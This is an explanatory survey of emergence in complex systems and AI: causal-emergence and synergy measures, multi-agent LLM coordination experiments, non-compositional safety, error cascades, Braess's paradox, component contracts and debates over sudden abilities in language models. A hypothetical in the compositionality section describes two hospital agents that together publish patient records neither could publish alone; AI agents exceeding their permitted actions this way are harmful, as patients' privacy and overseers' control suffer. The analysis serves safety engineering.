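Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, accept that the gain in overall effective information vanishes under observed probabilities, a point they also credit to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They reply that other measures of causation still show a gain. Hoel (2025) revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. Effective information is effectiveness, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplied by log₂n, where n is the number of states. One version of the new theory uses effectiveness alone. The four-state system then scores 0.81/2 = 0.41 and its coarse version 1/1 = 1, so the gain is 0.59. Hoel still recommends equal weights, but no longer needs them to find emergence.

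The four-state system shows why. If we choose D a quarter of the time in both descriptions, each carries 0.81 bits, but effectiveness is 0.41 for the four-state description and 0.81 for the coarse one. The coarse description still scores higher because we divide its information by 1 and the four-state description's by 2. Effectiveness makes sense as a measure of how reliably the states of a description lead to one another, but a higher score no longer shows that the coarse description is more informative.

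The three parity bits show how far the measures can diverge. They have eight states, each of which can lead to any of four, so their effective information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The coarse description "even or odd" also has 1 bit. By Hoel's original measure, the system therefore has no causal emergence, although Ψ is as high as it can be for a macro variable with two values. By the revised measure, the bits score 0.33 and the coarse description scores 1, so the system does have causal emergence.

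### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied Ψ and related tests to groups of LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop in which it plans, acts through tools and observes the result. In this experiment, each agent's only action was to choose a whole number from 0 to 50. The choices of all ten agents had to add up to a hidden target, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate, and did not know the others' guesses or the size of the group.

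Agents that all reason the same way do badly at this game. If ten agents always make the same guess, their total is a multiple of ten, so it can never hit a target of 253 and will swing between too high and too low. The agents need to behave differently from one another, but they cannot agree on how.

Riedl carried out 200 runs in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first, the agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. For V, Riedl used the difference between the group's total and the target, and for each agent, the difference between its guess and a tenth of the target. Riedl then reduced these differences to two levels, high and low, and compared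 the scores with those from shuffled data.

Only about 3.5 per cent of runs had a Ψ significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled the runs, the result was highly significant in every condition (p < 10⁻¹⁶). After corrections for bias and for trends over time, the median Ψ was about 0.07 bits. Both results can be true if many groups have an effect too small to detect in any one of them. The pooled result is reasonable evidence about LLM groups in general, but an engineer responsible for one group would learn almost nothing from that group's Ψ.

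A second test measured each pair of agents' synergy in predicting that pair's next guesses. The synergy was significant in 37 per cent of the runs with plain instructions, 44 per cent of those with personas and 18 per cent of those with the added instruction. A third test measured how much three agents' guesses together revealed about the group's next error. This was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But in the third condition, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two. Riedl concludes that the added instruction produced mainly alignment between pairs, and describes the resulting state as "robust but informationally redundant".

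The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and different roles, as human groups do. This is plausible, but it is based on one game, and the evidence that the added instruction improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

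### Synergy inside a language model

The same mathematics applies to the parts of a single model. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, which are arranged in layers and carry information from earlier in a text to the current word. While each model wrote responses of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the researchers recorded the strength of every head's output at each token. They then estimated the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads, averaged the results for each head, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

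Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The pattern appeared in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen model families, and in a DeepSeek model in which the researchers measured larger units called experts. Earlier work had found a similar division in the human brain, between regions for complex thought and regions for sensing and movement. In a small model called Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

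When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled heads in order of synergy, the models' predictions changed more than when they disabled heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced scores on a mathematics test more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced scores least. When they used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a small mathematics model, training the synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half. The choice of half made no significant difference when they trained the model on worked examples instead.

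These experiments are stronger evidence than the scores alone, because some heads would rank as the most synergistic even in a model with hardly any synergy. The interventions show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, and they are a step towards the evidence about internal mechanisms that Krakauer and colleagues want for trained systems. They do not show which abilities, if any, are emergent. The analysis covers only pairs of heads, reduces each head's output to a single number, and omits the layers between the attention heads, which contain a large share of a model's parameters.

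### Choices, data and danger

The exclusive-or and the copies were easy cases because only one solution fitted the equations. Usually the three equations don't determine the four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the terms, and most define redundancy. One common definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Another, I_min, makes a similar comparison for each value of Y and then averages the results.

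Both can go wrong. Suppose that two robots never interact and each simply repeats its own last move, left or right. Their present moves provide 2 bits about their next moves, 1 bit from each robot. Common sense would call both bits unique. But each robot provides 1 bit, so both definitions count 1 bit as redundant, even though the two bits concern different robots. The equations then set the unique terms to zero and the synergy to 1 bit. Riedl describes MMI as the conservative choice because it tends to overestimate redundancy. In the two-source equations it is the opposite, since

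Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red,

and every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties that researchers want are incompatible. Ψ avoids the problem, since it uses only mutual information.

Riedl's pair test has the same form as the two-robot example, so the baseline comparison matters a great deal. When Riedl repeated the test with three levels instead of two and removed trends over time, the groups with plain instructions and those with personas showed synergy, but those with the added instruction did not. When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that did not coordinate, only the groups with the added instruction showed synergy. Riedl prefers the second comparison because it is stricter, which seems right, but the choice of comparison reversed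 which groups showed synergy.

The number of terms is another obstacle. The full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas regard it as intractable for six or more sources, which rules it out for a group of ten agents. Researchers can study pairs or triplets instead, but may miss synergy that exists only in larger sets. A search of pairs would miss the synergy in the three parity bits, because any two of the bits give no information about the parity. Hoel's method has a similar problem, as the number of possible coarse descriptions grows very rapidly with the number of states.

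Even a small decomposition needs a lot of data. With two levels per agent, Riedl's pair test must estimate the probabilities of 16 combinations of present and next guesses, but a group that finds the target in round 15 provides only 14 transitions. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of information, which is why Riedl needed so many corrections.

Experiments can sometimes avoid this problem by making the other terms small. Riedl and Rosas reinterpret a study in which people answered questions alone and with an AI system. On questions the AI could not answer alone, it added almost no unique information, and on those that people could not answer alone either, there was little redundancy. People still improved on hard questions when they worked with the AI, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the remaining gain to synergy. They would count the gain as synergy even if the AI had only reminded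 someone of a forgotten fact.

None of these measures distinguishes good behaviour from bad. In Riedl's experiments with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled pair test was significant although the groups found the target in at most 14 per cent of runs. The problem is worse for a cloakroom swarm. Let V record each minute whether the doorway is jammed. If the doorway is never jammed or always jammed, V does not vary, so its entropy and Ψ are both zero. If the doorway is jammed for one minute in 10,000, V has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, and Ψ cannot exceed that figure, however many people the jam injures.

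## Why do guarantees about the parts not carry over to the whole?

Some guarantees about components do carry over to the whole. If every cloakroom robot keeps to its speed limit near guests, then so does the whole swarm, whatever its size. A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever every component does. Engineers can establish such a property by checking components one at a time, but many safety requirements are not compositional. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together because their abilities combine, because there are too many of them, or because they respond to each other.

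### Abilities that combine

Suppose a hospital uses two AI agents. One can read patients' records but cannot send anything outside the hospital. The other can post on the hospital's public website but cannot see the records. Neither agent can publish a patient's records on its own, but the two can do it together if they can exchange messages.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule S → T means that once all the capabilities in S are available, those in T become available too. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. To compute it, we start with C₀ = A and keep applying the rules:

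Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {everything in T, for each rule S → T with S ⊆ Cᵢ}.

We stop when a round adds nothing new. Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, interpreting the request and looking up the traveller's profile. The first round adds flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The second adds price comparison, which needs the profile and both searches. After five rounds the assistant has twelve capabilities. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance.

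A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the proof is a single example. Let the capabilities be u₁, u₂ and f, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

In the hospital example, u₁ is reading records, u₂ is posting on the website and f is publishing records. Two safe agents can form an unsafe pair only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, the pair could reach only what one of the agents could already reach alone.

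Checking every pair of agents would not be enough either, because a rule may need three capabilities held by three different agents, just as Ryan's secret-sharing scheme needs three people.

Despite the theorem, we can still check the whole by pooling the agents' capabilities, computing the closure and looking for anything forbidden. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. The hard part is writing the list, because somebody at the hospital has to realise that reading and posting together make publication possible.

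Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and claims only that its application to AI agents is new. The same effect occurs in logic programs and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. Spera works for an AI company, Minerva CQ, and the paper's methods are the subject of a provisional patent, so there is a commercial interest in the conclusion that checking components is not enough. This matters little for a theorem that anyone can verify by hand, but the rest of the paper needs care. Another of its theorems, which states that adding capabilities has diminishing returns, fails on the same example. If we start with nothing, u₁ alone makes one capability available and so does u₂, but the two together make three available.

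Spera also examined 900 records of AI tool use from two public datasets, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found that 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench. In ToolBench, a program inferred these dependencies. Two people who labelled a tenth of the sample by hand largely agreed with each other, but Spera accepts that the program might overcount or undercount. Checks on two further datasets were pending. Most such steps are harmless, such as producing an itinerary from a flight booking and a hotel booking. The 42.6 per cent figure suggests that the structure behind the theorem is common, but it does not measure how often safe agents combine into a dangerous group.

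### Too many of the same component

A group can also become dangerous when its components are identical and nothing changes except their number. Suppose that when an LLM agent makes an error, each agent in contact with it picks up the error with probability 0.04. (The figure is only illustrative.) In a group of n agents that are all in contact with one another, each has n − 1 contacts, so one error leads on average to

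R = 0.04 × (n − 1)

new errors at the next step. For ten agents, R is 0.36. The average number of agents affected, including the first, is then at most 1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + … = 1/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.6, and the cascade dies out. For fifty agents, R is 1.96, so the number of new errors nearly doubles at each step until the error starts to run out of unaffected agents.

To estimate how far it spreads, let z be the fraction of agents that eventually pick up the error. An agent escapes only if it picks up the error from none of its roughly 49z affected contacts. It escapes each one with probability 0.96, so

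1 − z = 0.96^(49z).

The only nonzero solution is z ≈ 0.80, so a cascade that takes off reaches about forty of the fifty agents. Not every cascade takes off, since there is a 14 per cent chance (0.96⁴⁹) that none of the first agent's contacts picks up the error.

The agents in the two groups are identical, so a test of one agent, or of one pair, would give the same 4 per cent in both cases. An emergence threshold is a number of components at and above which every system of a given kind has a certain property. Here the property is that one error leads on average to more than one new error, and the threshold is 27 agents, because R is exactly 1 for 26. The threshold is sensitive to the probability, and would be 35 agents at 3 per cent and 22 at 5 per cent. An engineer would need about 1,500 trials to measure a probability near 4 per cent to within one percentage point.

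*Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* (Xu, 2014) describes the same effect in a model of attacks on computer networks. At each step, defenders clean a compromised machine with probability β, and an attack crosses any given link with probability γ. The attack dies out if λ₁ < β/γ and persists if λ₁ > β/γ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which machines are linked. λ₁ measures how densely connected the network is, and equals n − 1 when all n machines are linked to each other.

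If β is 1 and γ is 0.04, the threshold β/γ is 25. Two separate networks, each with 25 machines and λ₁ = 24, will both eliminate the attack. If their owners link every machine in one to every machine in the other, λ₁ rises to 49 and the attack persists, although no machine or defence has changed. Before the networks were linked, both owners may have had sound evidence that their own network was safe.

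These calculations treat every contact as independent and equally risky. Real agents might be more willing to accept an error after hearing it from five others, or they might notice that it contradicts what the rest believe, so the true threshold could be lower or higher.

### Components that respond to each other

Adding a component that works perfectly can make the whole worse. The standard example is a paradox about traffic networks that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) analyses such problems as games, because each driver's best route depends on the congestion other drivers cause.

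Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns every morning. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and continues on a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two stages in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The authorities then open a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so fast that we can treat its travel time as zero. The first driver to try it takes about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still quicker than the motorway. So everyone ends up using both narrow roads, and every trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* calculates that a lone driver who went back to an old route would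 need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

The link is as fast as its designers intended, and each driver chooses the fastest available route, so separate tests of the link and the drivers would find nothing wrong. The link could even shorten the average trip slightly, to 64.7 minutes, if only 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes. But those 500 would take 45 minutes while everyone else took 67.5, so the others would want to use the link too.

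Plus Magazine cites the closure of 42nd Street in New York and the restoration of the Cheonggyecheon stream in Seoul as examples of the paradox in reverse, where removing a road improved traffic. These are weaker evidence than the arithmetic, since some drivers may have travelled at other times or stayed at home. UMass' *The Braess Paradox* lists related work on the internet, power networks and electric circuits. Electric current makes no choices, so the paradox requires only that the flow redistributes itself when a new path opens, not that the components are intelligent.

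Software also adapts in ways that help one component and harm the whole. A software circuit breaker cuts off requests to a service that seems to be failing, so that one fault does not spread. *PetClinic*, the test program in *Emergence-as-Code as a Foundation for Reliable Self-Governance* (2026), has a gateway that gets details of pets and their owners from one service and the history of visits from another. In an experiment, a circuit breaker on one copy of the gateway blocked calls to the visits service, although that service was healthy. The gateway left out the history and reported success. This response was correct for users who needed only the owner's details, but users who needed the history did not get it. Anyone monitoring the services and the success codes would have seen no problem.

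### Mogul's classification

Researchers were collecting failures of this kind long before LLM agents existed. In 2006, Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, called for better tools to anticipate, detect and diagnose them, and proposed classifying them both by what goes wrong and by why. The kinds of misbehaviour include:

- Thrashing: the system spends most of its effort switching between tasks and little on the tasks themselves.
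- Unwanted synchronisation: components that should act at different times fall into step and overload something they share.
- Unwanted oscillation: the system swings back and forth and never settles.
- Deadlock: every component is waiting for another, so none can act.
- Livelock: the components keep reacting to each other but make no progress.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) draws the last three distinctions for warehouse robots. If two robots meet in a corridor and each waits for the other to move, they are in deadlock. If both keep dodging to the same side, they are in livelock, which a monitor that checks only whether robots are moving would miss.

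The causes Mogul lists include massive scale, decentralised control, unexpected loads, misconfiguration and a lack of composability. Scale causes the error cascade, and decentralised control lets drivers fill the narrow roads. Lack of composability mostly restates the problem, since it means that guarantees about the parts do not carry over to the whole.

One of Mogul's examples is Ethernet capture. When two computers on a shared cable transmit at the same moment, their messages collide, and each waits a random number of time slots before trying again. The wait is either 0 or 1 slots after a message's first collision, and the number of options doubles with each further collision. Suppose computer A gets its message through after the first collision and B does not. A's next message starts with no collisions, but B's message has already had one. If they collide again, A picks from two numbers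 and B from four. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A goes first in five, B goes first in one, and they collide again in two. B's chances get worse each time it loses, so A can keep the cable to itself for a long time even though both computers are following the standard exactly.

Students who reviewed the paper for a course at Brown University were not sure that this was a new category. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, argued that an ant knows nothing of the colony but a programmer can usually see all of the system, so failing to predict the system's behaviour is no different from writing a program with a bug. We can call Ethernet capture a bug in the protocol, but nobody would find it by testing one computer, and the owner of one computer could not fix it alone.

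### Contracts between components

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby suspects that talk of emergence here is "more glitter than substance". Rushby attributes the failures to engineers not knowing all the requirements, all the behaviours of each component or all the interactions. If so, one remedy is to write down what each component needs from its surroundings. This is the idea behind assume-guarantee reasoning, and Spera cites work on it from as early as 1983.

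A contract for a component has two parts, an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about how it behaves when the assumption holds. We can write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "component M guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy A". The simplest rule for two components is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

Here "true" means there is no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. M₂ guarantees A, which M₁ assumes, so the pair guarantees G unconditionally. Engineers can check each component against its own contract and then compare the contracts, without working through every way the two could interact. They can also replace M₂ with any other component that guarantees A, without checking M₁ again.

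For a small case, take a file server that can handle 100 requests per second and 80 client computers that each send one new request per second. A client sends a request again, once, if it has had no answer after a second. We might write these contracts:

- Server: if at most 100 requests arrive per second, it answers each within a second.
- Clients: if every answer arrives within a second, they send at most 80 requests per second in total.

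The rule does not apply here, because neither side meets its guarantee unconditionally. Each assumption follows from the other side's guarantee, so the argument that the system is safe is circular. Suppose the server stalls for three seconds. Requests pile up, answers are late, and the clients send every request twice. The server now receives 160 requests per second but can handle only 100, so the queue keeps growing, answers stay late, and the clients keep sending requests twice. The overload continues long after the stall has ended. Both contracts still hold, because each guarantee applies only while its assumption is true, and both assumptions are now false.

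LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a similar failure in a real file server. The server kept no record of the requests it had already handled, so it carried out the duplicates too, while it was already overloaded. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) treats such persistent overloads as a separate class, because no component has crashed, slowed down permanently or sent false messages. Feedback between correct components keeps the failure going. This can happen even when each component would always return to a good state on its own.

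Some circular arguments are valid. If the system starts in a good state and each side's guarantee holds for one step longer than its assumption has held, then a system that has behaved well up to one moment will behave well at the next, and so on indefinitely. This shows that the server and its clients stay in the good state if nothing disturbs them, but not that they return to it after a stall.

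Limiting each client to one message per second, counting repeats, fixes the problem by removing the circularity. The clients then guarantee at most 80 requests per second whatever the server does, so the simple rule applies, with the server as M₁ and the clients as M₂. A three-second stall leaves a queue of 240 requests, which shrinks by 20 per second, so the server catches up in twelve seconds.

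### What contracts can handle

Contracts handle conjunction well if somebody has foreseen the danger. The hospital's records agent could have a contract that assumes no agent it exchanges messages with can post outside the hospital. The website agent doesn't meet this assumption, so the proof fails and the engineers learn why before they connect the two. Spera objects that contract proofs check a fixed arrangement against a property chosen in advance, whereas the closure covers everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. That wider coverage is an advantage when agents keep acquiring tools, but a closure computed from an incomplete list of rules is no safer than a contract with a missing assumption.

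Contracts can also deal with some thresholds. If every agent guarantees to communicate with at most 20 others, R is at most 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and one error affects on average at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, however large the group is. Many other behaviours need special proof methods to get a bound that holds for any number of agents. The bound here holds only if the probability does not rise above 4 per cent, whatever an agent has heard before. If repetition makes agents more credulous and the probability rises to 6 per cent, R can reach 1.2 and the bound no longer holds.

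Adaptation is the hardest problem for contracts. A contract for the original road network might guarantee trips of 65 minutes on the assumption that at most 2,000 cars use each narrow road. The drivers guarantee only that they will take the fastest route. Their choices happened to satisfy the assumption before the link opened but not afterwards, although no driver had broken a contract. A toll or a quota on the link could restore the assumption. A contract for an adaptive component is useful only if the guarantee holds whatever the component chooses or learns. Components that keep learning after testing, like those Holland described, may need something outside them to enforce the limit.

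Even a correct proof covers only the interactions that the people who wrote it considered. Rushby describes a case in which engineers verify that components A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q. When all three run together, P can fail because some behaviour of C, perhaps a malfunction, disturbs the interaction between A and B. Components may also be connected in ways that nobody designed. Rushby mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which were connected only in that debris from a burst tyre could hit a tank, as it did in the fatal crash of 2000. According to Rushby, such interactions are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

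A requirement on the whole system may be missing, or hard to divide among the components. Rushby reports Black and Koopman's observation that "collision" has no meaning at the level of a car's brakes, steering or accelerator. They suggest finding goals for the components that together amount to avoiding collisions, apart from an unknown remainder that is made as small as possible. Rushby doubts that goals combine so simply when components interact. Hazard analysis, which is part of building a safety argument, is meant to find the missing requirements.

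Some requirements apply to all of a system's runs taken together. Xu gives the example of average response time, which can stay within its limit even if one run is slow. A contract that describes what must happen in each run can set a maximum response time, but it cannot express a limit on the average alone.

Cryptographers have had to solve a version of this problem. Xu describes protocols that let several parties compute a result from their secrets without revealing them. Some are provably secure when they run alone but insecure when they run alongside others, because an attacker can then time messages across them. Cryptographers responded with a stricter standard, universal composability, which requires a protocol to stay secure whatever else is running. It is in effect a contract with no assumptions about the other protocols. But some computations can meet this standard only with an extra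 assumption, such as that attackers control fewer than half of the parties. If an attack can spread from party to party, that assumption is a claim about the whole system. If an attack spread through a network of fifty machines as the error did among fifty agents, the assumption would be false by the time the attack had reached forty of them.

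## Do AI models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow?

A group of LLM agents can cross a threshold just by growing, as the fifty agents in the error cascade did. Researchers have reported similar thresholds within single language models as their scale increases. Scale here means the number of parameters in a model (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the amount of computation used to train it. If larger models gain abilities without warning, a developer who tests a small model learns little about the dangers of the next one.

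### Three-digit addition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale, then climbs well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 models of 2020. On three-digit addition, the model with 6 billion parameters got about 1 per cent of answers right, the one with 13 billion about 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion about 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues take these figures from a later survey. The models are long obsolete, but the argument about them still affects how developers forecast.

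People can also misread a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural change they had proposed.

### A jump made by the metric

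Many of these jumps may come from the way researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Exact-match scoring gives a model one point if every token of its answer is right and nothing otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

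| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

As AI models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score rises so sharply that they seem to gain an ability suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, as their simple model assumes, but it still produces curves much like the published ones.

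The same reasoning applies to the addition figures. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The first rise came with a doubling in model size, and the second, larger rise came with a thirteenfold increase. For each tenfold increase in size, per-digit accuracy therefore rose faster in the first step.

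Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. When they re-scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of tokens that would need changing, the sharp jumps became gradual improvements. They also generated more test questions, because a model that gets one question in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The researchers also created apparent jumps in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

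Such a jump can still matter. A bank transfer with nine of its ten digits right fails or goes to the wrong account, so a model's usefulness for that task does rise from 3 to 82 per cent. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer could predict the rise by measuring per-token accuracy. They claimed that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have any.

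### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answer a higher probability, even while their scores were still at chance. They could not predict from this improvement the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

Size is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outperformed the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, because it was trained on more and better text. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pre-training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Pre-training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in its training text, so a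 lower loss is better.

Researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of text, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

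Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option, which also took off at the threshold. Another was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth away jumps in Google's LaMDA models. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With four options, a model that knows nothing does best by giving each of them 0.25, which scores

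0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 0.7, and each of the other three 0.1, has an average Brier score of 1.02. It could improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The Brier scores in the experiment did improve early, but they were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability is developing smoothly.

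The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of splitting text into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level. Du and colleagues also note that further thresholds may not appear at larger scales.

### The luck of the seed

Most graphs of ability against scale show one trained model per size. Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied the effect of changing only the seed. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models' scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

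The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might get a failure at one size and a success at the next, which would look like a sudden jump. With a different seed, the same sizes could give a smooth line. A larger size mostly improved the odds of gaining the ability, whereas an emergence threshold would mean that every model above a certain size had it. There was also a minimum size. Among models of one fixed width, highly successful ones appeared only with three or more layers.

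Zhao and colleagues still found the split when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the metric alone did not cause it.

Because training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent MMLU, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent MMLU, all 80 scored around 25 per cent or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent MMLU.

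Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, which means that much of this split concerns the answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects. Resetting two layers is also only a substitute for training from scratch. The addition experiments avoided both problems but used very small models, so the largest models may not depend as much on the seed.

### Evidence from inside the model

Both sides of this dispute rely on scores, but Krakauer and colleagues do not accept a jump in a score as emergence without evidence of new structure inside the network. Such evidence would include compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of what the network learned from one task to solve another. They think more familiar words, such as "learning" and "inference", adequately describe most of what AI researchers have called emergence.

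Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, turn this objection into three tests:

- Does a simple internal mechanism accompany the ability?
- Does intervening on the mechanism change the behaviour?
- Does the mechanism explain the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters?

Wei catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues report that researchers have not yet applied these tests to most of them.

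One recent experiment meets at least the first two. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model reads a sequence that starts with 1 and ends with 9, then the same sequence up to the 8, and should predict the final 9. The ability appeared at a different point in training for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models. In some of the smaller models it never appeared. Where it did appear, the probability of the right token rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next.

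At the same point, certain attention heads stopped spreading their attention evenly. Some began to focus on the previous token, and others on the token to be copied. The researchers then took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and made 16 of its heads use the attention patterns from just after the jump. This change alone produced most of the improvement. It does not settle the third test, because the 16 heads still depend on the rest of the network, which the experiment does not explain.

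A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests why such changes are abrupt. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to calculate 16 output bits, each the parity of three particular input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped sharply each time the network learned which inputs determined an output. Parity is a case of synergy, so a network that has found only two of the three bits predicts no better than before. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

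*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

A developer can plan for a sudden ability if it is predictable, whatever its mechanism. Forecasting can work very well once models have begun to improve at a task, and OpenAI has predicted results for a model trained with a thousand times more computation than the models used to make the prediction. Forecasting is hard when every existing model still scores at chance on the task.

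Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that it moves the take-off point towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They describe a model's score by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pre-training loss, E is the loss at which the ability takes off, B is the score before that point, and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. The take-off point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

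E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

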